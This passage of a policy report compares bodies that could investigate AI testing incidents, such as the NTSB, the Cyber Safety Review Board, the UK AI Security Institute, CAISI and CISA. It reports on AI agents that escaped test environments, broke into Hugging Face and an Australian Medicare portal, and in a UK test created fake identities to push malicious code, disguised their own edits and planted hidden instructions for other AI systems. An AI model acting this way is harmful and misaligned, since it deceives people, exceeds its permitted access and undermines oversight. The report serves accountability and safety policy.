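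Without the ban, Boeing's engineers would be helping to write the main evidence against their employer, and Boeing would want its lawyers involved in every conversation. Both sides would also press the NTSB to word its findings for a jury. Under the present rule, NTSB investigations have "no adverse parties" and do not determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame, according to the National Agricultural Aviation Association's *NTSB Investigation Process*.

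The ban applies to damages suits, so it does not stop the FAA from fining an airline or a prosecutor from bringing charges. A 2010 EU regulation goes further. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), it bars the use of information collected in major aviation investigations to punish people or pursue legal claims, though it lets national authorities make exceptions.

Victims would lose little under a similar rule for AI, because they could still obtain the run records and the managers' messages through discovery. The rule would also give a developer less reason to run its own inquiry through lawyers to keep the result privileged.

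### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The closest precedent in computing was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which lasted less than three years. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security established it in February 2022 on the model of the NTSB. Its members were government officials and experts from private companies, who all kept their ordinary jobs. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA managed and funded it, according to MeriTalk.

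Its best-known report, from April 2024, concerned Microsoft. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China had read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organizations, including the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. They forged login credentials with a digital signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and should already have retired. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, with the help of detailed logs that the department paid extra for.

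The board spent about seven months on the review and gathered information from 20 organizations and experts, including Microsoft, which cooperated fully. It concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also obtained an important correction to Microsoft's public account from September 2023, which said the hackers had probably got the key from a file that a computer saved when it crashed. Microsoft later told the board that it had found no such file containing the key, but it did not correct its public account until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked when it would. How the hackers got the key remains unknown.

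Anthropic also revised its explanation of its three intrusions, on its own initiative. The Microsoft case shows that an outside board can prompt a correction when a company is slower to make one.

The board could not order Microsoft to do anything, but its report still had consequences. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a congressional committee in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. Microsoft also tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. It had begun a security programme in November 2023, before the report came out, so the report did not cause all the improvements.

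The board had no subpoena power. The Department of Homeland Security asked Congress in 2023 to give the board limited subpoena power, but Congress did not. The Microsoft review therefore depended on Microsoft's willingness to answer, just as METR and Redwood's investigation depended on OpenAI's. As a large supplier to the government, Microsoft had good reasons to cooperate with a federal board, but a company with less to lose could have refused.

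The board's members also had conflicts of interest. Heather Adkins, the deputy chair, stepped aside from the Microsoft review because she worked for Google, a competitor. An AI board that drew its experts from the main developers would lose many of them this way in every case. The existing board also lacked control over its own agenda. Biden's order told it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers reached federal agencies through a software supplier, but it never produced that review.

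On 20 January 2025, the first day of the second Trump administration, the acting homeland security secretary removed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. His memo, quoted in The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*, cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". The board never finished its investigation of Salt Typhoon, an intrusion into American phone and broadband networks that investigators attribute to China. *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), by a Columbia University computer scientist who had worked with two other committees of the department, called the move dangerous and political. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* reported that some observers had considered the board one of CISA's few bright spots.

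In May 2025, four Democratic senators asked the department to re-establish the board (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025). As far as public reports show, the board has no new members. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face 18 months after the dismissals, the government had no working body responsible for reviewing major computer intrusions and publishing the lessons.

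The board was easy to dismantle because it rested on an executive order and had no permanent investigators. The NTSB is harder to abolish because it was created by an Act of Congress and has a permanent staff, but it can still face political pressure. President Trump dismissed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on FTC commissioners probably makes such dismissals easier. Eight months after Brown's dismissal, the remaining members nevertheless blamed a federal agency for the Washington collision.

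### Proposals for an AI incident board

In 2024, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase proposed an independent AI investigation agency in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. After a significant incident, an independent board would look for the root cause and recommend safety measures, much as the NTSB does.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposed a more forceful version a year later. Its government agency could obtain all the information it needed for a root-cause analysis and require developers to adopt the security changes it recommended. In aviation, the NTSB investigates and a separate body, the FAA, makes the rules. Combining these powers would prevent developers from ignoring the agency's recommendations. But the agency would be investigating failures of measures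 it had ordered, and developers would treat its investigators as they treat any regulator.

*Beyond Training* (2026) defends keeping operators, regulators and investigators in separate bodies, arguing that otherwise operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicize them. It is easy to imagine reports being politicized in the United States, where the White House's Super Intelligence Force both receives incident reports and promotes the industry.

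At state level, Michelle Sipics of the Aspen Policy Academy designed a procedure for Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* reports that government officials, developers and industry experts would investigate incidents together, focusing on causes rather than enforcement. Companies would pledge to publish the findings. The plan covers only companies that join a state programme offering exemptions from some rules, so Utah can require cooperation in exchange for the exemptions. It would not cover a test inside OpenAI's offices in California.

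The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would not create an accident-investigation board. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes incident reports to a new under secretary of commerce, yearly audits, and continuous assessment of the largest developers by licensed private organizations. Officials would at least learn of a case like the Hugging Face attack, because the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts any loss of control of a model as a reportable incident, even if no one is hurt.

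The licensed organizations would have some of the access an investigator needs, including access to staff, systems and unredacted records. But the developer hires them, and they can lose their licences if a model they verified turns out not to be safe enough, unless they had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix. After a serious incident, such an organization would have a strong interest in showing that it had given the right warning, so it would be a poor choice to lead the investigation, though it would be a valuable witness.

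| Body or proposal | Who investigates | Access to evidence | Power to order changes | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Permanent staff, with experts from the parties | Custody of wreckage; subpoenas | None | Factual file and final report |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Part-time officials and company experts | Whatever organizations chose to provide | None | Final report |
| The 2025 incident-regime proposal | A government agency | Everything necessary to find the root cause | Yes | Not guaranteed |
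| Aspen plan for Utah | Officials, developers and industry experts | By agreement with participating companies | None; the focus is on prevention | Findings, under a pledge |
| FRONTIER Act | No incident board; licensed organizations assess the largest developers | Records, staff and systems | The commerce secretary, if catastrophe is imminent | Redacted audits and yearly anonymized incident data |

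Few of the people demanding a response to the July attack asked for an investigation board. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the Senate in September to require government safety standards and independent audits. Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models. These measures might make incidents less likely, but they would leave developers in charge of explaining any that occurred. EU law has a similar weakness. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), providers must investigate their own incidents, and nothing specifically requires providers of AI systems, as opposed to providers of the models inside them, to report the results.

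### Aircraft wreckage and run records

A manufacturer cannot alter a crashed aircraft lying in a field, while an AI developer holds the evidence of a testing incident on its own servers. This difference is the strongest objection to copying the NTSB, but aviation investigators also depend on companies' records. In the Boeing case, the company could not produce any record of who had opened the panel and had already overwritten security video from the factory. The cockpit voice recording was also lost, because the recorder kept only the last two hours of sound and nobody switched it off in time. Congress then required recorders that keep 25 hours.

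The NTSB has also investigated a failed test of an AI system. In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The board used the car's recorded data to establish that the software had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It named the distracted safety driver as the immediate cause and also criticized Uber's management of the tests. Nobody had to rely on Uber to learn of the accident, whereas Services Australia learned of the intrusion into its Medicare portal from OpenAI.

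Aircraft carry flight recorders because regulators require them, and regulators decide what they must record. A law could likewise require records of AI agent tests and specify what they must contain. The Commission considers advance record-keeping essential because evidence of what led to an incident is often scattered and easily overwritten by the time the provider notices, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The EU's voluntary Code calls for signatories to keep their documentation for at least five years, but it is less clear that this covers every raw run record.

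A preservation rule for testing incidents would need to cover several things:

- the run records, including those of agents that seem to have played no part;
- the settings and logs of the test environment;
- the messages of the staff who ran the test and responded to alarms;
- the exact version of the model, with its instructions and safeguards as they were.

Digital evidence is in one respect easier to preserve than wreckage. Before repairing its software server in July, OpenAI could have copied the entire disk and given the copy to an investigator without delaying the repair. A model, unlike a destroyed aircraft, can also be run again. A board with custody of the internal model could have repeated the agents' decisions under different conditions, which METR and Redwood could not do because OpenAI had blocked access to the model.

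A developer could still tamper with its records before handing them over. To guard against this, it could send an outside body a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's records. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that reveals nothing about the contents but will not match the records if anyone changes them later. It cannot prove that the records were complete when the fingerprint was made, or expose an agent that faked its own commands while the system was recording them.

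The need to protect trade secrets and dangerous methods is a weaker objection to an investigation board than to full publication. The NTSB already examines manufacturers' confidential designs, and the law restricts when it may publish them. It also publishes transcripts of cockpit conversations but not the recordings. An AI board could read a working attack and publish only a description of it. The important change is that the board would decide what to remove, instead of the developer. Senator Hawley complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" of the July attack, according to Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026), and outsiders cannot tell whether he is right.

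It can also be hard to tell whether a testing incident is an accident or a crime. If an accident turns out to be a crime, the NTSB hands the lead in the investigation to the FBI or local police. In the first days of the Hugging Face attack, nobody outside OpenAI could have known which it was. The law would have to let a board preserve evidence from the start, before it is decided who will lead.

Cross-border incidents seem easier to investigate under a system like aviation's. Under the international rules for air accidents, the country where a crash happens normally leads the investigation, and the country that built the aircraft may appoint a representative and technical advisers. Under similar rules, Australia would have led the Medicare investigation, and an American board could have obtained OpenAI's records for it. The Australian parliamentary committee had nobody in the United States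 to obtain those records.

The hardest problem may be deciding what counts as a cause. Aircraft investigators can test whether metal cracked under a certain load. Wei and Heim describe incident investigation in AI as immature, and the disagreement between METR and OpenAI over what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face supports their view. An AI board would sometimes have to report that it could not establish why a model acted as it did, but it could still determine who restarted the tests and what that person knew.

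### Penalties and candour

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach procedure and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA. The crash helped persuade the FAA to create the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which pilots, controllers and others use to report mistakes and near misses.

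NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 because people hesitated to confess to the FAA. NASA removes names before it shares the reports. A person who reports a violation within ten days can also avoid a fine or a suspended licence, but only if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation.

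People who want similar protection for AI developers argue that a company will not volunteer information that leads to a fine. Wei and Heim studied nine safety-critical industries and found that few reporting systems succeed at both learning and accountability. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary hub for AI incidents, modeled on aviation.

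Opponents object that a company could escape the consequences of its carelessness by confessing to it. Hawley wants AI developers to pay for the harm their products cause, as other manufacturers do. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories argue that the companies have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, which makes a reward for honesty seem too generous.

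Aviation also provides evidence for this worry. Under a separate FAA programme, an airline can avoid a fine if it promptly discloses a violation and fixes it. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. It then kept flying them for days with an FAA supervisor's knowledge, although the programme required it to stop the violation at once. Inspections later found cracks in six of the aircraft. Two FAA inspectors exposed this, and Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million.

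A simple calculation shows what both sides are arguing about. Let *R* be the cost to a developer of reporting an incident, including penalties and bad publicity, *p* the probability that the incident will come out anyway, and *C* the cost if it comes out after the developer has hidden it. A developer that cares only about money will report if:

*R* < *p* × *C*

Suppose a developer would lose $50 million if an incident it had hidden came out, and the chance of that is 10% (all figures here are invented). The expected cost of silence is then $5 million, so the developer would not report the incident if reporting cost $8 million. It would report if immunity reduced that cost to $4 million, or if the chance of discovery rose to 20%, which would raise the expected cost of silence to $10 million. Since most victims of the 2026 incidents noticed nothing, the chance of discovery may well be low,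 and immunity is only one way to make up for that.

The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which is much weaker protection than immunity. The law firm act legal compares this with the EU's data-breach rules, under which a notification does not automatically lead to sanctions, but says it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice. Even if it does, the Commission can follow up a report with further questions, as it did after OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, and a private plaintiff can still try to obtain the facts behind the report.

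The aviation conditions suggest a reasonable compromise for AI. A developer that promptly reported the failed escape of 8 May could have avoided a penalty for it, because nobody outside the company had suffered harm. The July break-in would not qualify, and neither would a decision to continue testing after a known escape, since that decision was deliberate. The protection should lapse if the developer leaves out known facts or fails to fix the problem. It should never block a victim's claim for compensation, because the regulator has no good reason to give up a claim that belongs to someone else.

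The Australian parliamentary committee's proposal would stop regulators from penalizing a developer on the basis of information it had to report. It needs similar limits, because otherwise a developer could mention its worst decision in a compulsory report and force the regulator to prove the same facts by other means.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can make concealment riskier for a developer. California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report safety concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. To be protected, the employee must reasonably believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report,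 and brief their officers and directors on the reports at least quarterly.

SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An OpenAI safety engineer who opposed the restart of 7 July would probably qualify, but a colleague who maintained the software server and saw the same evidence might not. The danger requirement is also hard to meet, because SB 53 sets a high threshold for a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees, but usually only if they reasonably believe that the company has broken a law, and it is doubtful that the restart broke one.

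SB 53 doesn't protect an employee who warns the hacked company or the press. It also doesn't cover contractors' staff, so a worker at Irregular who knew that Anthropic's test environment was connected to the internet would have to rely on other laws for protection.

Federal protection for whistleblowers is uncertain. The discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 included such protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The official summary of the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced a month later, lists none. The bill would replace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, and the summary names SB 53 as one of the laws affected. The summary does not mention what would happen to SB 53's protection for employees.

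## Which bodies have both legal power and technical skill

Most of the bodies that could investigate a testing incident have either legal power or technical skill, but not both. California's attorney general can force OpenAI to hand over run records, but he is not known to have experts who could re-run its models to find out why they misbehaved. The UK's AI Security Institute has such experts, but it can't force OpenAI to give it anything.

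### The skills an investigation needs

*Network forensics* means reconstructing an intrusion from the traces it leaves on servers. A few incident responders can do this on ordinary computers, and companies such as CrowdStrike sell the service. Getting access is harder, because a full account requires both the victim's logs and the developer's. Transluce had neither for its work on US government sites. *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (Education Week, 2026) reports that Transluce took its findings to OpenAI, which said it would review them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) lists tracing agents' actions among the security problems that still need much more research.

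Reading run records in bulk takes a lot of computing and people who can design automated searches and check samples by hand. METR and Redwood used about $400,000 of model time on some 1,300 records, or roughly $300 a record. At that rate, reading the 141,006 test runs in Anthropic's first search would cost more than $40 million. An investigator could spend much less by filtering out uneventful runs early, but would then need to check what the filter had missed.

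To re-run a model under the same conditions, an investigator needs the exact version, its instructions and tools, the safeguards in place at the time, and the records up to the decision in question. Normally only the developer can supply the model. The investigator's staff must be able to rebuild the test environment, this time with no way to reach anyone else's computers.

Judging whether a model's stated reasoning can be trusted takes researchers who study model behaviour, and they need the full reasoning, not a summary. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) gives an example from Anthropic's three intrusions. Claude Mythos 5 noted that it was on the live internet and that its actions would be a real attack, then reasoned its way back to the belief that it was in a simulation. An investigator could quote passages to support either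 view of whether the model knew the attack was real. Resampling gives better evidence, but it requires the ability to re-run the model.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is a research organization inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to The Indian Express. It has no statute of its own, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it would need new legislation to gain the legal power to make companies share models. The institute also says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

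It is better funded than its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes some extra American money and puts the British budget at almost six times the American total, which implies nearly $90 million. It also reports that the British institute has more than three times CAISI's staff.

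Developers give the institute access to models before release under voluntary agreements. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access returned after 17 days. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the institute was then testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But in September the institute had written that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The institute is Britain's best-qualified public body, but it could not have re-run Mythos 5.1 if the model had broken into a British company at that time.

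### The institute's own incident

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute itself caused a testing incident. It was comparing two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks on which agents practise attacks, and ran seven models 122 times in total. Its *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately disabled the developers' filters against cyberattacks and given the agents internet access, so none had to escape to get online.

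On the morning of 28 July, a security alert showed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. They then reviewed all the runs, using automated searches and checking by hand, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them.

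| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions came from one Mythos 5 agent. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026) reports that its most serious sequence of actions lasted 34.5 hours. The agent researched the people who maintained the software project and invented several identities to win their approval. One fake account claimed to have checked the code and found nothing harmful, and another thanked it for the review. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look innocent and considered returning under a new name. A maintainer refused the code.

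Agents also sent real people files and messages, some containing harmful code, and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems. One left a public offer to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used. The institute found no real-world harm from these actions but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The rates in the table also show why re-running a model can be expensive. Suppose that an investigator wants a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. With *r* as the rate per run, the number of reruns *n* must satisfy:

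1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

At the Mythos 5 rate of 9 in 43, that takes 13 reruns, and at the GPT-5.6 Sol rate of 1 in 35, it takes 104. These figures are rough because agents that reused each other's accounts were not acting independently. Comparing two explanations would take many more reruns than seeing the behaviour once.

The institute blamed both the models and itself. The agents were persistent, and some prompts had misled them into believing that the task could not be solved within its intended limits. But in other runs, agents broke the limits even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The institute had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, had no monitoring designed to watch the test live, and had been slow to reconsider internet access as models improved. It could not say when the main agent understood that its actions were real, and it said its analysis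 so far was mixed.

### Who should investigate a public tester

The institute told GitHub first, then published its account on 4 August, a week after the alert. That was much faster than OpenAI's notice to Australia. But the institute was still examining its own conduct, and the minister responsible for AI was already defending it, telling The Indian Express that the institute "caught it and stopped it quickly". That is true if measured from the alert, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July.

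The institute said it intended to have METR conduct an independent review and that the two were still working out the scope. METR has not published a result. It has relevant experience and no obvious reason to protect a British ministry. But the institute chose its own reviewer, as OpenAI did, and METR depends on Anthropic and OpenAI for access to the models it studies.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the obvious public alternative, but it helped to repair the institute's test environments. It could therefore give evidence about the repairs, but someone else should judge them. After the recent incidents, the NCSC's technology chief warned that detecting misconduct after the fact would not be enough, which applies to the institute as much as to the developers. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes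 the tighter internet controls, live monitoring and review of test design that followed, after which the institute could resume most of its testing.

Britain's Health Services Safety Investigations Body investigates patient safety in England's health system. It can require people to supply information and protects much of what staff tell it, but it has no remit over AI. A similarly independent investigator for AI could start with the institute's run records, which the government can hand over without a new law. It would still need Anthropic and OpenAI for the models. Independence matters because the tester has a reason to blame the model, and the developers have a reason to blame the tester's open internet connection.

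Private testing firms raise the same problem. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's models had also reached the public internet from a misconfigured test environment at Irregular, the firm behind Anthropic's first three intrusions. OpenAI said the problems were over, based on what Irregular had told it.

### CAISI

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the US Commerce Department. By October 2026 it had been officially renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It tests models under voluntary agreements, and its duties have never been written into law by Congress. Transformer considers CAISI's technical staff among the best in Washington, but nobody is legally required to follow their advice.

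CAISI's base budget has been $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years. A bill to establish CAISI in law would provide $20 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, and cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason to act quickly.

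Money may be a smaller problem for CAISI than the administration's control over it. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor resigned within months. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. By November, former officials were telling the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office.

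Some people see an advantage in this, since a centre closer to the president might get more money and attention. But an investigation of OpenAI would lose credibility if the White House could weaken or suppress its findings. CAISI isn't publicly known to have investigated any of the 2026 incidents. Transformer noted that, before those incidents, the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's latest models had credited the British institute with finding several weaknesses and CAISI with finding none.

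### CISA and the FBI

The cybersecurity agency CISA has a firmer legal footing. Congress created it by statute in 2018 to protect federal computer systems and help operators of critical infrastructure protect theirs. At the start of 2025 it had roughly 3,300 employees and a budget of about $3 billion, but it lost around a third of its staff that year. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that former officials fear it can no longer prepare utilities and banks for attacks by AI.

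CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but not to OpenAI. It could therefore order those agencies to search their logs for traces of AI agents and collect the results in one place, though it has announced no such order. The Education Department checked its systems after the attempted attack on its website and reported no impact. CISA's main public contribution has been voluntary guidance, issued with two other agencies in October. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls it the government's most detailed advice on securing test environments.

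The FBI has a better combination of skill and power, since it employs forensic specialists and can get a warrant to search a company's servers. But a warrant requires probable cause to believe the search will turn up evidence of a crime, and the criminal intent that hacking laws require is hard to find in these cases. If the FBI closed a case without charges, the public might never learn what it had found.

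*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, observed that outsiders depended on voluntary disclosure for information about the attack. Compulsory demands for information have since reduced that dependence, but no body with the power to compel a technical account has yet produced one.

### The bodies compared

| Body | Power to compel a developer | Technical skill | Independence | Duty to publish | Power to order a remedy |
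|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and model access, with fines | 40 safety staff; can appoint experts | Part of the European Commission | Has published its questions, not the answers | Can require risk measures or withdrawal |
| EU Scientific Panel | None; asks the Commission to act | 60 experts | Commission appoints them | Members have signed confidentiality declarations | None |
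| State offices receiving incident reports | Short reports only | California's is an emergency-management office | Public bodies | California's reports yearly to legislators from 2027 | None; the attorney general can sue |
| Super Intelligence Force | Demanded reports without citing a statute | A defence official is building its warning system | Answers to the president and also promotes AI | None announced | None announced |
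| Federal Trade Commission | Documents and sworn testimony | Lawyers lead; no known model experiments | President can dismiss commissioners | Only complaints and orders | Orders, usually for 20 years |
| State attorneys general | Subpoenas; California got a count of over 80 losses of control | No known model experiments | Outside the president's control | Lawsuits are public | Through a court |
| Australian parliamentary committee | Summonses, weak outside Australia | Relied on witnesses | Members of both houses | Published a final report | None |
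| US Senate committees | Subpoenas; none reported here | Can ask federal auditors for help | Party majority controls subpoenas | No findings published | None |
| Courts and private plaintiffs | Discovery of messages and records | Hired experts | Judge is independent | Protective orders hide much evidence | Injunctions or damages |
| FBI and prosecutors | Warrants and subpoenas | Forensic specialists | Under the Justice Department | None if no charges follow | Penalties through a court |
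| METR and Redwood | None; OpenAI invited them | Studied about 1,300 run records | OpenAI set the scope | Published after OpenAI's redactions | None |
| CrowdStrike | None; OpenAI hired it | Commercial forensics | OpenAI paid | None; OpenAI published the findings | None |
| Embedded evaluators | None; voluntary pledges | Would work inside the developer | Developer can set the terms | No public rule | None |
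| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | Access to necessary materials | Must have experience with AI safety specialists | Developer chooses and pays | Developer publishes a redacted report | None |
| Other auditors and evaluators (California, EU Code, White House accord) | None of their own | Qualification rules vary | Developer normally pays | At most, summaries where necessary | None |
| National Transportation Safety Board | Subpoenas, in transport only | Permanent investigators | President dismissed its vice chair in 2025 | Factual file and final report | None |
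| Cyber Safety Review Board | None | Officials and company experts | Government dismissed all members in 2025 | Published a report on Microsoft | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | Tests unreleased models | Inside a ministry; relies on developers | None; published its own incident | None |
| CAISI | None | Tests models with a small staff | Informally reports to the White House | Stopped publishing in June | None |
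| CISA | No general power | Network security staff | Part of Homeland Security | No known duty over these incidents | Over federal agencies only |
| Hacked organizations | None before suing | Hugging Face rebuilt about 17,000 actions | Free of the developer, but an interested party | None to publish a full account | None |

The AI Office comes closest to having everything an investigation needs, but its staff is small and there is a dispute over whether the AI Act applies to models in testing. Courts can compel evidence and order remedies, but they have to rely on experts who usually work for one side.

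### Joining skill to power

Regulators can borrow specialists, an arrangement called *secondment*, largely under existing rules. US federal agencies can already borrow people from universities and some nonprofits, normally for up to two years. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty". If CAISI lent the FTC five experts at a hypothetical $250,000 each per year, it would spend $1.25 million a year, an eighth of its base budget, unless the FTC reimbursed it. Many experts also come from the developers, and federal ethics rules would generally bar recruits for a year from cases involving a recent employer.

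A regulator can instead appoint outside experts for a single case, as the AI Office may. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has long used a similar power. It can appoint a "skilled person" to examine a bank, or require the bank to hire one that the regulator approves, and the bank pays either way. Large reviews take months and can cost millions of pounds. The same approach would suit AI developers, who can afford it, but the regulator should appoint the experts itself.

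A joint team lets each organization keep its own staff and powers. The European Commission, for example, opened the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency in 2023, and its scientists help the officials who enforce the rules for large online platforms. A joint team can expect to work at about the pace of the British institute and the NCSC, which took about eight weeks to complete the first phase of repairs to one organization's tests, with everyone cooperating. In Washington, a team from the FTC and CAISI would have both the legal power and the technical skill but a weak claim to independence, because both bodies have close ties to the White House.

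The skilled people and the evidence may also be in different countries. National AI institutes have run joint tests of agents, in which Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the UK led the work on cybersecurity. CAISI and the British institute have agreed to share research and testing, but neither can share records that a developer never gave it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several countries' institutes use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, which should make it easier for them to repeat each other's work.

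Regulators can also obtain compelled evidence from other countries. The US SAFE WEB Act lets the FTC use its investigative powers to help a foreign agency investigating similar misconduct. Australia could ask the FTC to obtain OpenAI's messages about the Medicare breach, but the FTC could refuse, and the law expires in September 2027 unless Congress renews it. The British and Australian privacy regulators took about 16 months to reach findings in their joint investigation of Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, and the British regulator then spent years in court over whether British law applied to the company.

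A group that President Obama appointed found in 2013 that foreign requests for evidence in criminal cases took about ten months on average when the evidence was held in the United States. A developer could delete run records or retire a model in that time. Under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which Australia, Britain and the United States have all joined, one country can ask another to have computer data preserved for at least 60 days while it prepares a formal request. That would protect the records, but only in a criminal investigation, and it would not require the developer to keep the model running.
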